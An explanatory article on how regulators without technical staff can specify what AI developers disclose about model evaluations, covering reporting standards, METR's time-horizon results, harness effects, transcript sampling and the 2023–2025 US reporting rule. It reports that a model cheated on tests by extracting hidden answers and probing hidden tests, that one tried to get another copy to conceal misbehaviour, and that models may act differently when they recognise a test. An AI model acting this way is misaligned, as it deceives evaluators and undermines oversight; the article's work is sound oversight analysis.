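# How regulators without in-house expertise specify what AI developers must disclose about model evaluations

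## Why regulators struggle to ask for evaluation results

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run many such tests around a release, and several governments now require them to report the results. The companies covered vary by law. Most of the officials who receive these reports cannot run the tests themselves and can only partly judge other people's tests, but they still have to specify in advance, in legally binding terms, what a company must tell them.

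Regulators have little settled practice to copy. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in January 2026 that consistent ways of making evaluations valid and repeatable are "only beginning to emerge". The statement is in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice published with a draft guide to one common type of test.

### One test, from the tasks to the system card

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model and wants to test whether it could help people break into computer systems. In the test, the model acts on its own through software tools. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, covers most of the choices that follow. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. The guide does not cover tests in which a model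 acts on its own through software tools, but according to the guide, many of its practices also apply to them.

1. The developer decides what to measure. It could test what the model knows about hacking, whether the model can break into a system by itself, or how much better a novice does with the model than with a search engine. It picks the solo break-in, which is cheaper than a trial with human novices.
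2. It builds the tasks: 160 practice systems, each with a planted flaw. Easier flaws would raise the score. So might published exercises, because the model could have met them in training.
3. It picks a version of the model. The final one isn't ready, so staff test a version from three weeks earlier.
4. It decides whether to leave the safeguards on. If it does, the model refuses some tasks, and a low score may reflect the refusals rather than a lack of skill.
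5. It writes the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.
6. It decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through better prompts, longer reasoning, extra training or repeated attempts. The guide warns against tuning the set-up on the same tasks that produce the final score, and suggests as a starting point keeping 20–30% of them apart. The developer tunes on 120 tasks and scores the model on the other 40.
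7. It sets the number of attempts. One try per task measures something different from ten tries with any success counting.
8. It defines success and chooses a judge. A program can check whether the model reached a hidden file, but partial progress calls for a human grader or a second model. Somebody should also read the transcripts, the full records of what the model received and did in each run, because a model can score well by finding a solution file that the testers forgot to remove.
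9. It decides what score would be worrying, and how much of all this to publish.

The model solves 6 of the 40 tasks. The developer summarizes the whole evaluation in one sentence of the system card, the public document describing a model's tests and safeguards at release: "The model solved 15% of our internal cyber tasks, below our threshold for additional safeguards."

A developer can truthfully report that its model solved 6 out of 40 tasks without disclosing whether the safeguards were on, how many tries the model had, or whether the threshold was set before the score was known. The same model might have solved half the tasks with the safeguards off and ten tries at each. The score is also imprecise because there were only 40 tasks, which gives it a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

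### What the developer holds

The developer made all nine decisions and keeps the records of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but keep much of this private. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since the details can be commercially valuable or useful to attackers.

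In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found seven things that companies hold and their opponents lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and the surrounding tools. Expertise matters most here because it affects whether a party can frame a targeted request at all. The paper also describes a catch-22 in which a claimant needs information to justify a demand for information. Courts mostly don't help the claimant out of it. In 21 of 24 proceedings where the parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, judges declined to order disclosure. A regulator with a statutory right to documents avoids part of this problem, but it still has to know which documents to request.

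The developer also gains from a favourable result. In the invented test, a score above the threshold would mean extra safeguards and perhaps a delayed release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. A reporting duty can make this conflict worse. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company that must disclose its test results may prefer to test less thoroughly.

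Governments could narrow the gap by hiring experts, but they find that difficult. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a 2025 US source that describes "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and links it to uncompetitive pay. Companies are willing to lend their own experts, but the advice those experts give partly reflects the company's interests. Brundage and colleagues think most governments will keep struggling to build and retain the necessary skills. They argue for a mostly private auditing industry, so they have some reason to stress this difficulty, but at least the pay problem is hard to dispute.

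Regulators vary in how much technical expertise they have. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has technical staff, while some US state offices started with little capacity and have had to build it. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) reports that the EU's national authorities have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. That study looked at supervised trial schemes for AI products, not at frontier models.

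Expertise varies in kind as well as amount. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses Collins and Evans's distinction between interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a credible conversation with developers, and contributory expertise, which is enough to build the systems. An official with interactional expertise could go through the nine decisions above and notice that the system card doesn't mention the safeguards. Rerunning the test would take contributory expertise, or something close to it.

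### How a request fails

Sometimes a regulator's request is too narrow. Suppose it sends a developer an information request (a formal demand for named documents or answers by a deadline) for all cyber test results on released models. The request doesn't cover a stronger version that only the company's own staff use, and the company has no duty to mention it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that, at an earlier stage, a regulator may need to know a model's capabilities or the computing power behind it to show that the law covers the developer, yet have no right to demand those facts until it has shown that. A request can also be too vague. The US executive order of 2023 called for "information, reports, or records" on the training of powerful models, but Kolt and colleagues observed at the time that it did not specify what the reports had to contain.

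A developer can also give a true but unhelpful answer to a good question, like the 15% figure. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) find that developers' published reports frequently omit basic details of method. They also point to the practice of reporting scores only for models with safeguards applied, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses the safeguards. Developers may also leave some tests out of their reports entirely. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes questions on whether the developer withheld results from evaluations of earlier versions and whether the version it tested differs from the one it released.

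More documentation does not always solve this problem. Cen and colleagues describe FST, another DNA-analysis program, whose published method did not mention that it left out weakly informative stretches of DNA. Reviewers discovered the omission, which overstated the likelihood of guilt, only after a court order gave them access to the source code.

The third possibility is a false answer that the authority cannot detect. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A developer can also report a false result in good faith, because a model may behave differently when something in the task suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may notice it is being tested without mentioning it. A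 right to demand documents does little to expose false results. Someone has to read the transcripts or run the test again, and even that may not be enough if the model is good enough at hiding what it can do.

These failures need different remedies, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every legal regime. The first is who writes the requirement. It could be a legislature, an agency, a drafting group that includes companies, or in effect the developer itself, and whoever it is must know enough to ask for the right thing. The second is how precise the requirement is, since a vague one invites the 15% sentence. The third is who, if anyone, checks the answer. The fourth is what the authority can do when it doubts the answer, such as send a letter, demand more records, test the model, or impose a fine. Kolt and colleagues expect legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting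 to push companies into building reliable reporting processes. That seems right, so long as someone has a realistic chance of catching the misreport.

### Three ways to write the requirement

An authority can specify the exact test. In the cyber example, it would supply the forty tasks, require safeguards to be turned off, allow ten tries and set a pass mark of, say, 20%. Officials then only have to compare the score with the pass mark, and the authority needs experts mainly to draft the test, when it can borrow them. But a fixed test becomes less useful over time, as models improve until nearly all of them score near the top, or the tasks end up in their training data, although keeping the tasks secret reduces that risk. Testing every model under the same conditions is also less fair than it looks, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with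 a better one.

The authority can instead specify what the report must contain and let the developer choose the test. For example, McCaslin and colleagues' standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, each with a minimum and a higher bar for full credit. A developer has to state how many items the test had, which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were active. It also has to state what score would count as strong evidence that a dangerous ability is absent or present and, for full credit, whether it chose that score before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues had five people grade two real reports with a near-final version of the standard, then reworded criteria based on their feedback. The researchers expect extending STREAM to cybersecurity to be fairly straightforward.

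Applying STREAM to the invented system card would expose most of the missing facts, but STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer can meet every criterion with a badly flawed test if the report gives enough detail for an expert to see the flaws. An authority without such an expert would have a complete report and still be unable to interpret it.

The remaining option, which real laws combine with the others, is to require the developer to publish a method and follow it. The method usually appears in a safety framework, which states which risks the developer tests for, how it tests for them, and at what thresholds it acts. The authority then checks whether the developer ran the tests it said it would run and acted on the results as it said it would. This is closer to what lawyers and consumer-protection officials already do, and it does not require judging whether a score of 15% is dangerous.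 However, the developer sets its own standard, and a promise of "appropriate testing" is very hard to break.

### Who sees the answer, and who checks it

A disclosure requirement also has to specify who will receive the report. If the report is public, rival companies, academics and journalists examine it, and a regulator with few specialists can use their criticism. A public report must, however, leave out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. A confidential report to the regulator can include both, but then outsiders can't point out what is missing.

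Several proposals would give different audiences different levels of detail. Kolt and colleagues, who included Google DeepMind researchers, would have developers share training details only with government, but share risk findings and safeguards with other participating developers and independent experts as well. They add that a government body receiving this material needs the technical competence to analyse it and the security to protect it. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer omit hazardous details from its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

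Two kinds of outsider can do the checking. An external evaluator tests the model itself, and would run the forty cyber tasks or better ones of its own. An auditor checks whether a developer's claims and practices match a law, a standard or the developer's own framework. It would ask for the transcripts, confirm that the model solved 6 of the 40 tasks, and find out when the company set its threshold. The roles can overlap, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose include both.

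Independent evaluation depends on access to models, which developers largely control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who gets access and what kind, and that researchers who test models without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user at the end of 2025. Their auditing scheme has four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

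## What a request must pin down: one test with several results

Unstated test conditions can change a result by much more than a few percentage points. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before its release and got three results, the highest more than twenty times the lowest. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) explains them.

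### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR rates models by their time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish such a task in much less than ten hours.

To calculate the horizon, METR times people with relevant expertise on the tasks. It then runs the model on each task (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* puts this at around eight runs per task) and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If a model solves nearly everything in the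 suite, h depends on a few very long tasks, and scoring a handful of runs differently can change it a lot.

Many of Sol's runs could be scored differently because the model cheated. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Elsewhere, it put exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used for scoring. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's system card also acknowledged cheating.

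| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so that interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

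Suppose a regulator had required OpenAI to report "the model's 50% time horizon on METR's task suite". Answers of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours would all have been true. An answer of 11.3 hours would have made Sol look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) recounts that METR had put that model at 12 hours. An answer of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, might have led officials to ask whether the model could take over AI research. Adding the confidence interval would not have solved the problem, because the interval around 11.3 hours doesn't include 71. It reflects random variation under one scoring rule and doesn't account for the choice of rule.

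METR's standard rule of marking cheating runs as failures makes sense for measuring software skill, since a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But a regulator may also care about the cheating itself, because finding a test's hidden files is a skill that matters for security, and the rule lowers the score of a model that uses it. A regulator should therefore ask for the cheating rate as a separate result. It should also ask for the instructions the model received, because METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat.

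METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator that asked only for the time horizon would have missed this evidence.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

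The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives two scores for OpenAI's next flagship model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

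The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. At "high", two settings lower, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI staff looked at some of Sol's attempts to understand its low scores. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

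When Astra came out, the comparison that spread did not account for the difference between harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. A regulator comparing companies needs results from the Standard harness, but one that wants to know what a model could do for a capable user would learn more from the Provider Adapter.

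OpenAI's staff looked for a fault because the score seemed too low. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is good news for the developer. Its staff therefore have less reason to check whether a bad setting caused it, so a regulator has to ask.

### A model request

A regulator that cannot run these tests can still ask how the tester ran them. It could make the following eleven demands for every evaluation that a developer relied on when deciding to release a model.

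1. State exactly which version of the model the tester used, whether it matches the released version, and which safeguards were on. The model's name is not enough, because companies change the underlying system without changing the name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 observations of the field in which OpenAI identifies its system's configuration. None of the six model names they followed, including dated versions, pointed to a stable enough system over two months. Safeguards need the same care. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports that Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, against 0% for Astra. The sentence gives the state of the safeguards only for Sol.

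2. Describe the tasks, how many there were, how the tester chose them, and how many were already public. About 15% of METR's tasks were public in March 2026. Removing them cut the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, although METR (2026) thought the high scores behind the difference were legitimate. The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The developer should also name the edition of the test. METR updated its measurements in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

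3. Describe the harness, and give results both on a common harness and on the best one the developer has.

4. List the prompts, tools, extra training and reasoning effort used for elicitation, along with the limits on computing, time and money. Report every setting tried. Asking only for the highest setting assumes that more effort always gives a higher score, and it may not. On the Standard harness Astra scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with no reasoning effort at all.

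5. State how many times the model tried each task and how the tester combined the attempts. If a model has a 15% chance on each try, and the tries are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten tries about 80% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that lacks a skill may fail every time. The tester therefore has to report the actual results for one try and for several.

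6. Define success, say who or what judged it, and give the result under each reasonable treatment of disputed runs. For Sol, this demand would have produced all three time horizons.

7. Give the confidence interval and say which sources of error it leaves out. METR's human completion times are themselves uncertain, for example. By one METR estimate from March, correcting for this might shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to 60%.

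8. Say who the human comparison group were, how many took part, and how the tester calculated their results. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of its game environments. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both can be true, because the 48% is a score for efficiency, which falls when a player needs many moves. ARC Prize's baseline for each level is also the median number of moves among the players who completed it, so people who gave up do not count.

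9. Name the organisation that ran the test, the access and time it had, and anyone who could change or block its findings. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it also warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

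10. Report every departure from the test plan or from the test designer's recommended method, including any runs left out.

11. State what result would have stopped or delayed the release, and when the developer wrote this down. Without an answer, officials can't tell whether the test had any bearing on the decision.

The developer will want to redact some details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) has a sensible rule that redactions should protect sensitive information but not hide findings merely because they are unfavourable. The regulator could require a reason for each redaction.

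### How the request compares with existing standards

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers most of these demands, including those on elicitation, scoring, number of runs, uncertainty and human baselines. Under STREAM, developers should also state what evidence would have overturned their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

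STREAM has no separate criterion for who ran the test or for cheating. The lack of one for cheating is understandable because many chemistry and biology benchmarks consist of questions and answers, which give a model fewer chances to tamper with the test than writing and running code would. When the model acts on its own in a test, the developer must describe what counts as success, but an accurate description could still leave out a case like Sol's.

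In other respects, STREAM goes further than the model request. A developer has to report how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed about what the results meant. These answers would be especially useful to a regulator with few specialists, because an official may be unable to find the weak point in a biology test but can still follow up on a disagreement among the people who ran it.

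McCaslin and colleagues also tried to avoid vague questions. They would ask whether someone independent had reviewed the test's answer key, rather than how the developer made the test. The specific question is harder to answer with a general assurance, and a lawyer can tell whether the developer has answered it.

Other formats cover some of what STREAM leaves out. McCaslin and colleagues mention Audit Cards, which record the resources an evaluator had and any independent review, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers disclosing a benchmark's limitations. The AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations.

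Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to score the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cards were among the most detailed at the time. For most evaluations, two of the researchers graded independently before all three settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, fully or partly, by at least one card, and the other seven by none. No card gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

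Individual evaluations met fewer criteria than that total suggests, because each card did well on different criteria. OpenAI's best-documented test of o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The best-documented test of Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

Some omissions changed the meaning of the scores. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. In the o3 card, OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one right answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of the card would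 have missed this improvement, although OpenAI did nothing improper, because it had disclosed the format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, and the companies published their cards before it existed, so the scores are weak evidence of how developers report in late 2026. They do show that developers could meet most of the criteria without new science, because at least one company was already meeting each of these. Even with a detailed rubric, the researchers could not avoid some subjective judgement, which is a warning for regulators.

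### Why regulators need transcripts, and who should pick them

A complete answer to all eleven demands is still the developer's own account. Transcripts let someone else check it, for instance to see whether a model did the work or found a hidden answer. They can also reveal that scores are too low, as they did when OpenAI's staff looked at Sol's attempts at the puzzle games. STREAM requires a developer to publish one example task and answer and, for full credit, to say whether the example is representative. One example helps a reader understand the test but isn't enough to check the results. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its own rule on sample outputs.

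The regulator should choose the sample of transcripts, because even an honest developer will tend to pick clear, successful runs. The developer should first file its report with a numbered list of every run, including abandoned ones. The regulator should then draw numbers at random. Fixing the list beforehand makes it harder for the developer to drop awkward runs after it sees the draw.

How many transcripts should it draw? Suppose a share p of them contradicts the report. One random transcript then has a chance of 1 − p of being consistent with it, and n transcripts have a chance of (1 − p)^n of all being consistent. The chance of drawing at least one contradiction is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, five transcripts give a chance of about 23%, and it takes 59 to reach about 95%. If only 1% of transcripts contradict the report, the regulator needs 299 for the same 95% chance. (The formula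 assumes that the pool is much larger than the sample. With a small pool the chances are somewhat better.)

The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every contradiction. If the reader misses half of them at random, the chance of catching one in 59 transcripts falls from 95% to about 78%. Someone who cannot follow the code may miss nearly all of them, even in a bigger sample. Regulators without technical staff would have to bring in a reader, preferably one who doesn't work for the developer.

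A simple random draw can also miss the runs that matter most. In Sol's case, cheating affected several of the long tasks that most influenced the time horizon. If most runs come from shorter tasks, most of the sample will too. The regulator could draw separately from long and short tasks, and from successes and failures. In tests for dangerous abilities, failures deserve particular attention because a refusal, a broken tool or a tight time limit may have caused them, making the model look less capable than it was.

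### When the model recognises the test

Even an honest report with good transcripts can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Models may recognise tests because some of the text they learn from is about AI testing, and because test tasks often look tidier or more contrived than real work. A model that recognises a test might follow rules it would break elsewhere, or hold back an ability if it infers that a high score would lead to restrictions.

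METR observed that Sol reasoned substantially about its test environment. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, because this suggested it would also notice more serious problems. The examples were also fairly overt. But catching clumsy concealment is weak evidence that a company would catch skilful concealment. METR partly concedes this, saying it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

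This makes Astra's 0% for going beyond its authorised target hard to interpret. The model may have become better at staying within its limits, as OpenAI believes, or better at recognising when someone is checking, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone. A regulator can at least ask how often the model mentioned being tested, and whether it behaved differently in those runs. It can also ask whether the developer trained the model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR sees OpenAI's decision not to penalise what the model writes there as a good sign, because penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR thinks ruling out successful evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

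## The US federal reporting rule of 2023–2025 and what followed

The first US attempt to make developers report their tests was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building the most powerful models. A president cannot create a power to demand company documents by executive order alone, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that US industry can supply the national defence.

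The order, printed as *EO 14110* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), initially applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. A company can count operations without knowing what its model can do, so officials don't have to judge the model's abilities to decide who must report. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests (structured attempts to find a system's flaws).

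The order left the testing method to NIST. NIST's *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks* describes the job as writing guidelines and benchmarks for harmful capabilities, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Until NIST wrote its red-teaming guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run in four areas: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They did not have to run any tests, so a company that had never tested its model for biological risk could truthfully report that it had no results.

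### Four topics and a questionnaire

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, had to implement the order. It began with a mandatory survey of known developers in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

The rule covered US citizens and residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the country. It applied if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or acquired a computing cluster with fast networking and a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in about twelve days. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It planned a separate survey for biological models.

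Reporting would have worked as follows:

1. By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company would email BIS about any activity above the thresholds, including anything it planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, BIS would give the company 14 days to resubmit it, and repeat this until the answer was complete.
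4. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days, though it could ask for more time.

A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

The questions had to cover the order's three subjects (training, weights and red-team results) and "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks, but they could also cover other topics. The rule did not specify what a company had to disclose about a test, such as the model version, the number of attempts or the effort put into elicitation. It also didn't mention NIST's guidance, although the order had tied the red-team results to it. The rule left these matters to the BIS staff who would write the questionnaire.

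This design has advantages for an authority that doesn't yet know what to ask. If the first answers had shown that companies counted repeated attempts differently, BIS could have asked about attempts the next quarter without amending the rule. BIS also would not have had to prove that the rule covered a company before questioning it, because companies had to come forward themselves.

But the questionnaire's quality depended on the expertise of the people writing it. BIS could have put all eleven demands of the model request into its first questionnaire, or asked for "a summary of red-team results" and received the 15% sentence. The 14-day deadline for incomplete answers has the same weakness, because an official has to know what a complete answer includes to notice what is missing. Outside researchers could not have helped, since the answers were confidential.

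In 2024, Kolt and colleagues had proposed that independent experts from universities and civil society advise the government on what developers should report, especially in fields where officials lack expertise. They also suggested sending different information to different agencies, such as biological findings to a biosecurity agency. Their list of documents was more demanding than BIS's list of topics because it included the code and data behind safety evaluations and records of all safety incidents. To encourage companies to take part, only developers that contributed information would receive safety information from the others. BIS could have adopted the expert panel without changing much else in its rule.

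Another weakness was that the reporting schedule followed the calendar rather than model releases. If a developer finished its tests in late August, after answering that summer's questions, and released the model on 1 September, its next notification would be due on 15 October. Even if BIS sent questions that day, the answers might not arrive until mid-November, more than ten weeks after the release.

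### Authority, burden and secrecy

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 and especially sought views on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store the data. It did not single out the questions about tests, which were the hardest part to get right. BIS had already stated its position in the proposal on the points where the rule was most open to challenge.

One issue was whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had legal authority for the rule. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, and it expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. BIS argued that test results belong in such a study. Manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft and missile launchers, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy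 could manipulate them. It also needed to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. The argument is strong for models that defence contractors use and for tests of weapons-related abilities. It is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, since similar reasoning could bring almost any widely used technology under the act. The rule never took effect, so no court had to decide whether it exceeded the authority the act gives.

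BIS estimated that reporting would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time, which is very little for a company that can afford a training run of this size. However, BIS made the estimate before writing the questions, and answering a detailed questionnaire about dozens of evaluations could have taken much longer.

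BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive". The act bars the government from publishing it unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. That restriction does not protect companies' answers from hackers, and BIS had not decided how it would store them.

The rule would also have done little to verify what companies reported. BIS promised "detailed reporting" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), but the rule included no audits or government testing. BIS might have used the act's inspection powers if it doubted an answer, but it would still have needed someone who could interpret the findings.

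### What ended in January 2025

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. BIS had not finalised its rule, which appears as a proposal in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The quarterly reports therefore never began. The technical guidance was also incomplete. A copy of a NIST web page held by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025) shows that NIST's document on managing the misuse of powerful models was still a draft in January 2025.

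The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try the same approach as long as Congress keeps the act's information powers in force. The approach is fragile, however, because a single presidential order was enough to withdraw the Commerce Department's instructions to collect the reports.

### A private rulebook and a one-page accord

In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on testing frontier models, but made participation voluntary. Nixon Peabody's *Executive order on AI and security* (2026) describes a standardised framework under which the government reviews a model's cybersecurity before release. The law firm advised developers to check who would review their models and how the government would protect their secrets.

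The administration kept the framework private. After the White House met with the largest AI companies in early August, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported on the resentment this secrecy caused. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that members of Congress need to see it while they work on a law. Secrecy can make sense for individual test questions, but it is harder to justify for the general rules, because it prevents outsiders from judging whether the review is demanding and from helping the government improve it.

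On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page accord commits each company to internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the team's and the auditor's reports.

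The auditor's job is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work. That could include reading transcripts and rerunning tests, but the accord doesn't specify this. None of the four commitments requires a report to a government agency, so officials might not learn of a critical audit. The signatories will meet to set the standards themselves. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no enforcement mechanism and quotes Trump describing it as "morally binding".

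The White House and the companies met again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before they have agreed minimum standards to audit against.

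### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can already compel testimony and documents. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts wrote on 30 October that the FTC was "expected" to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. This prediction does not confirm that the FTC had served any such demand.

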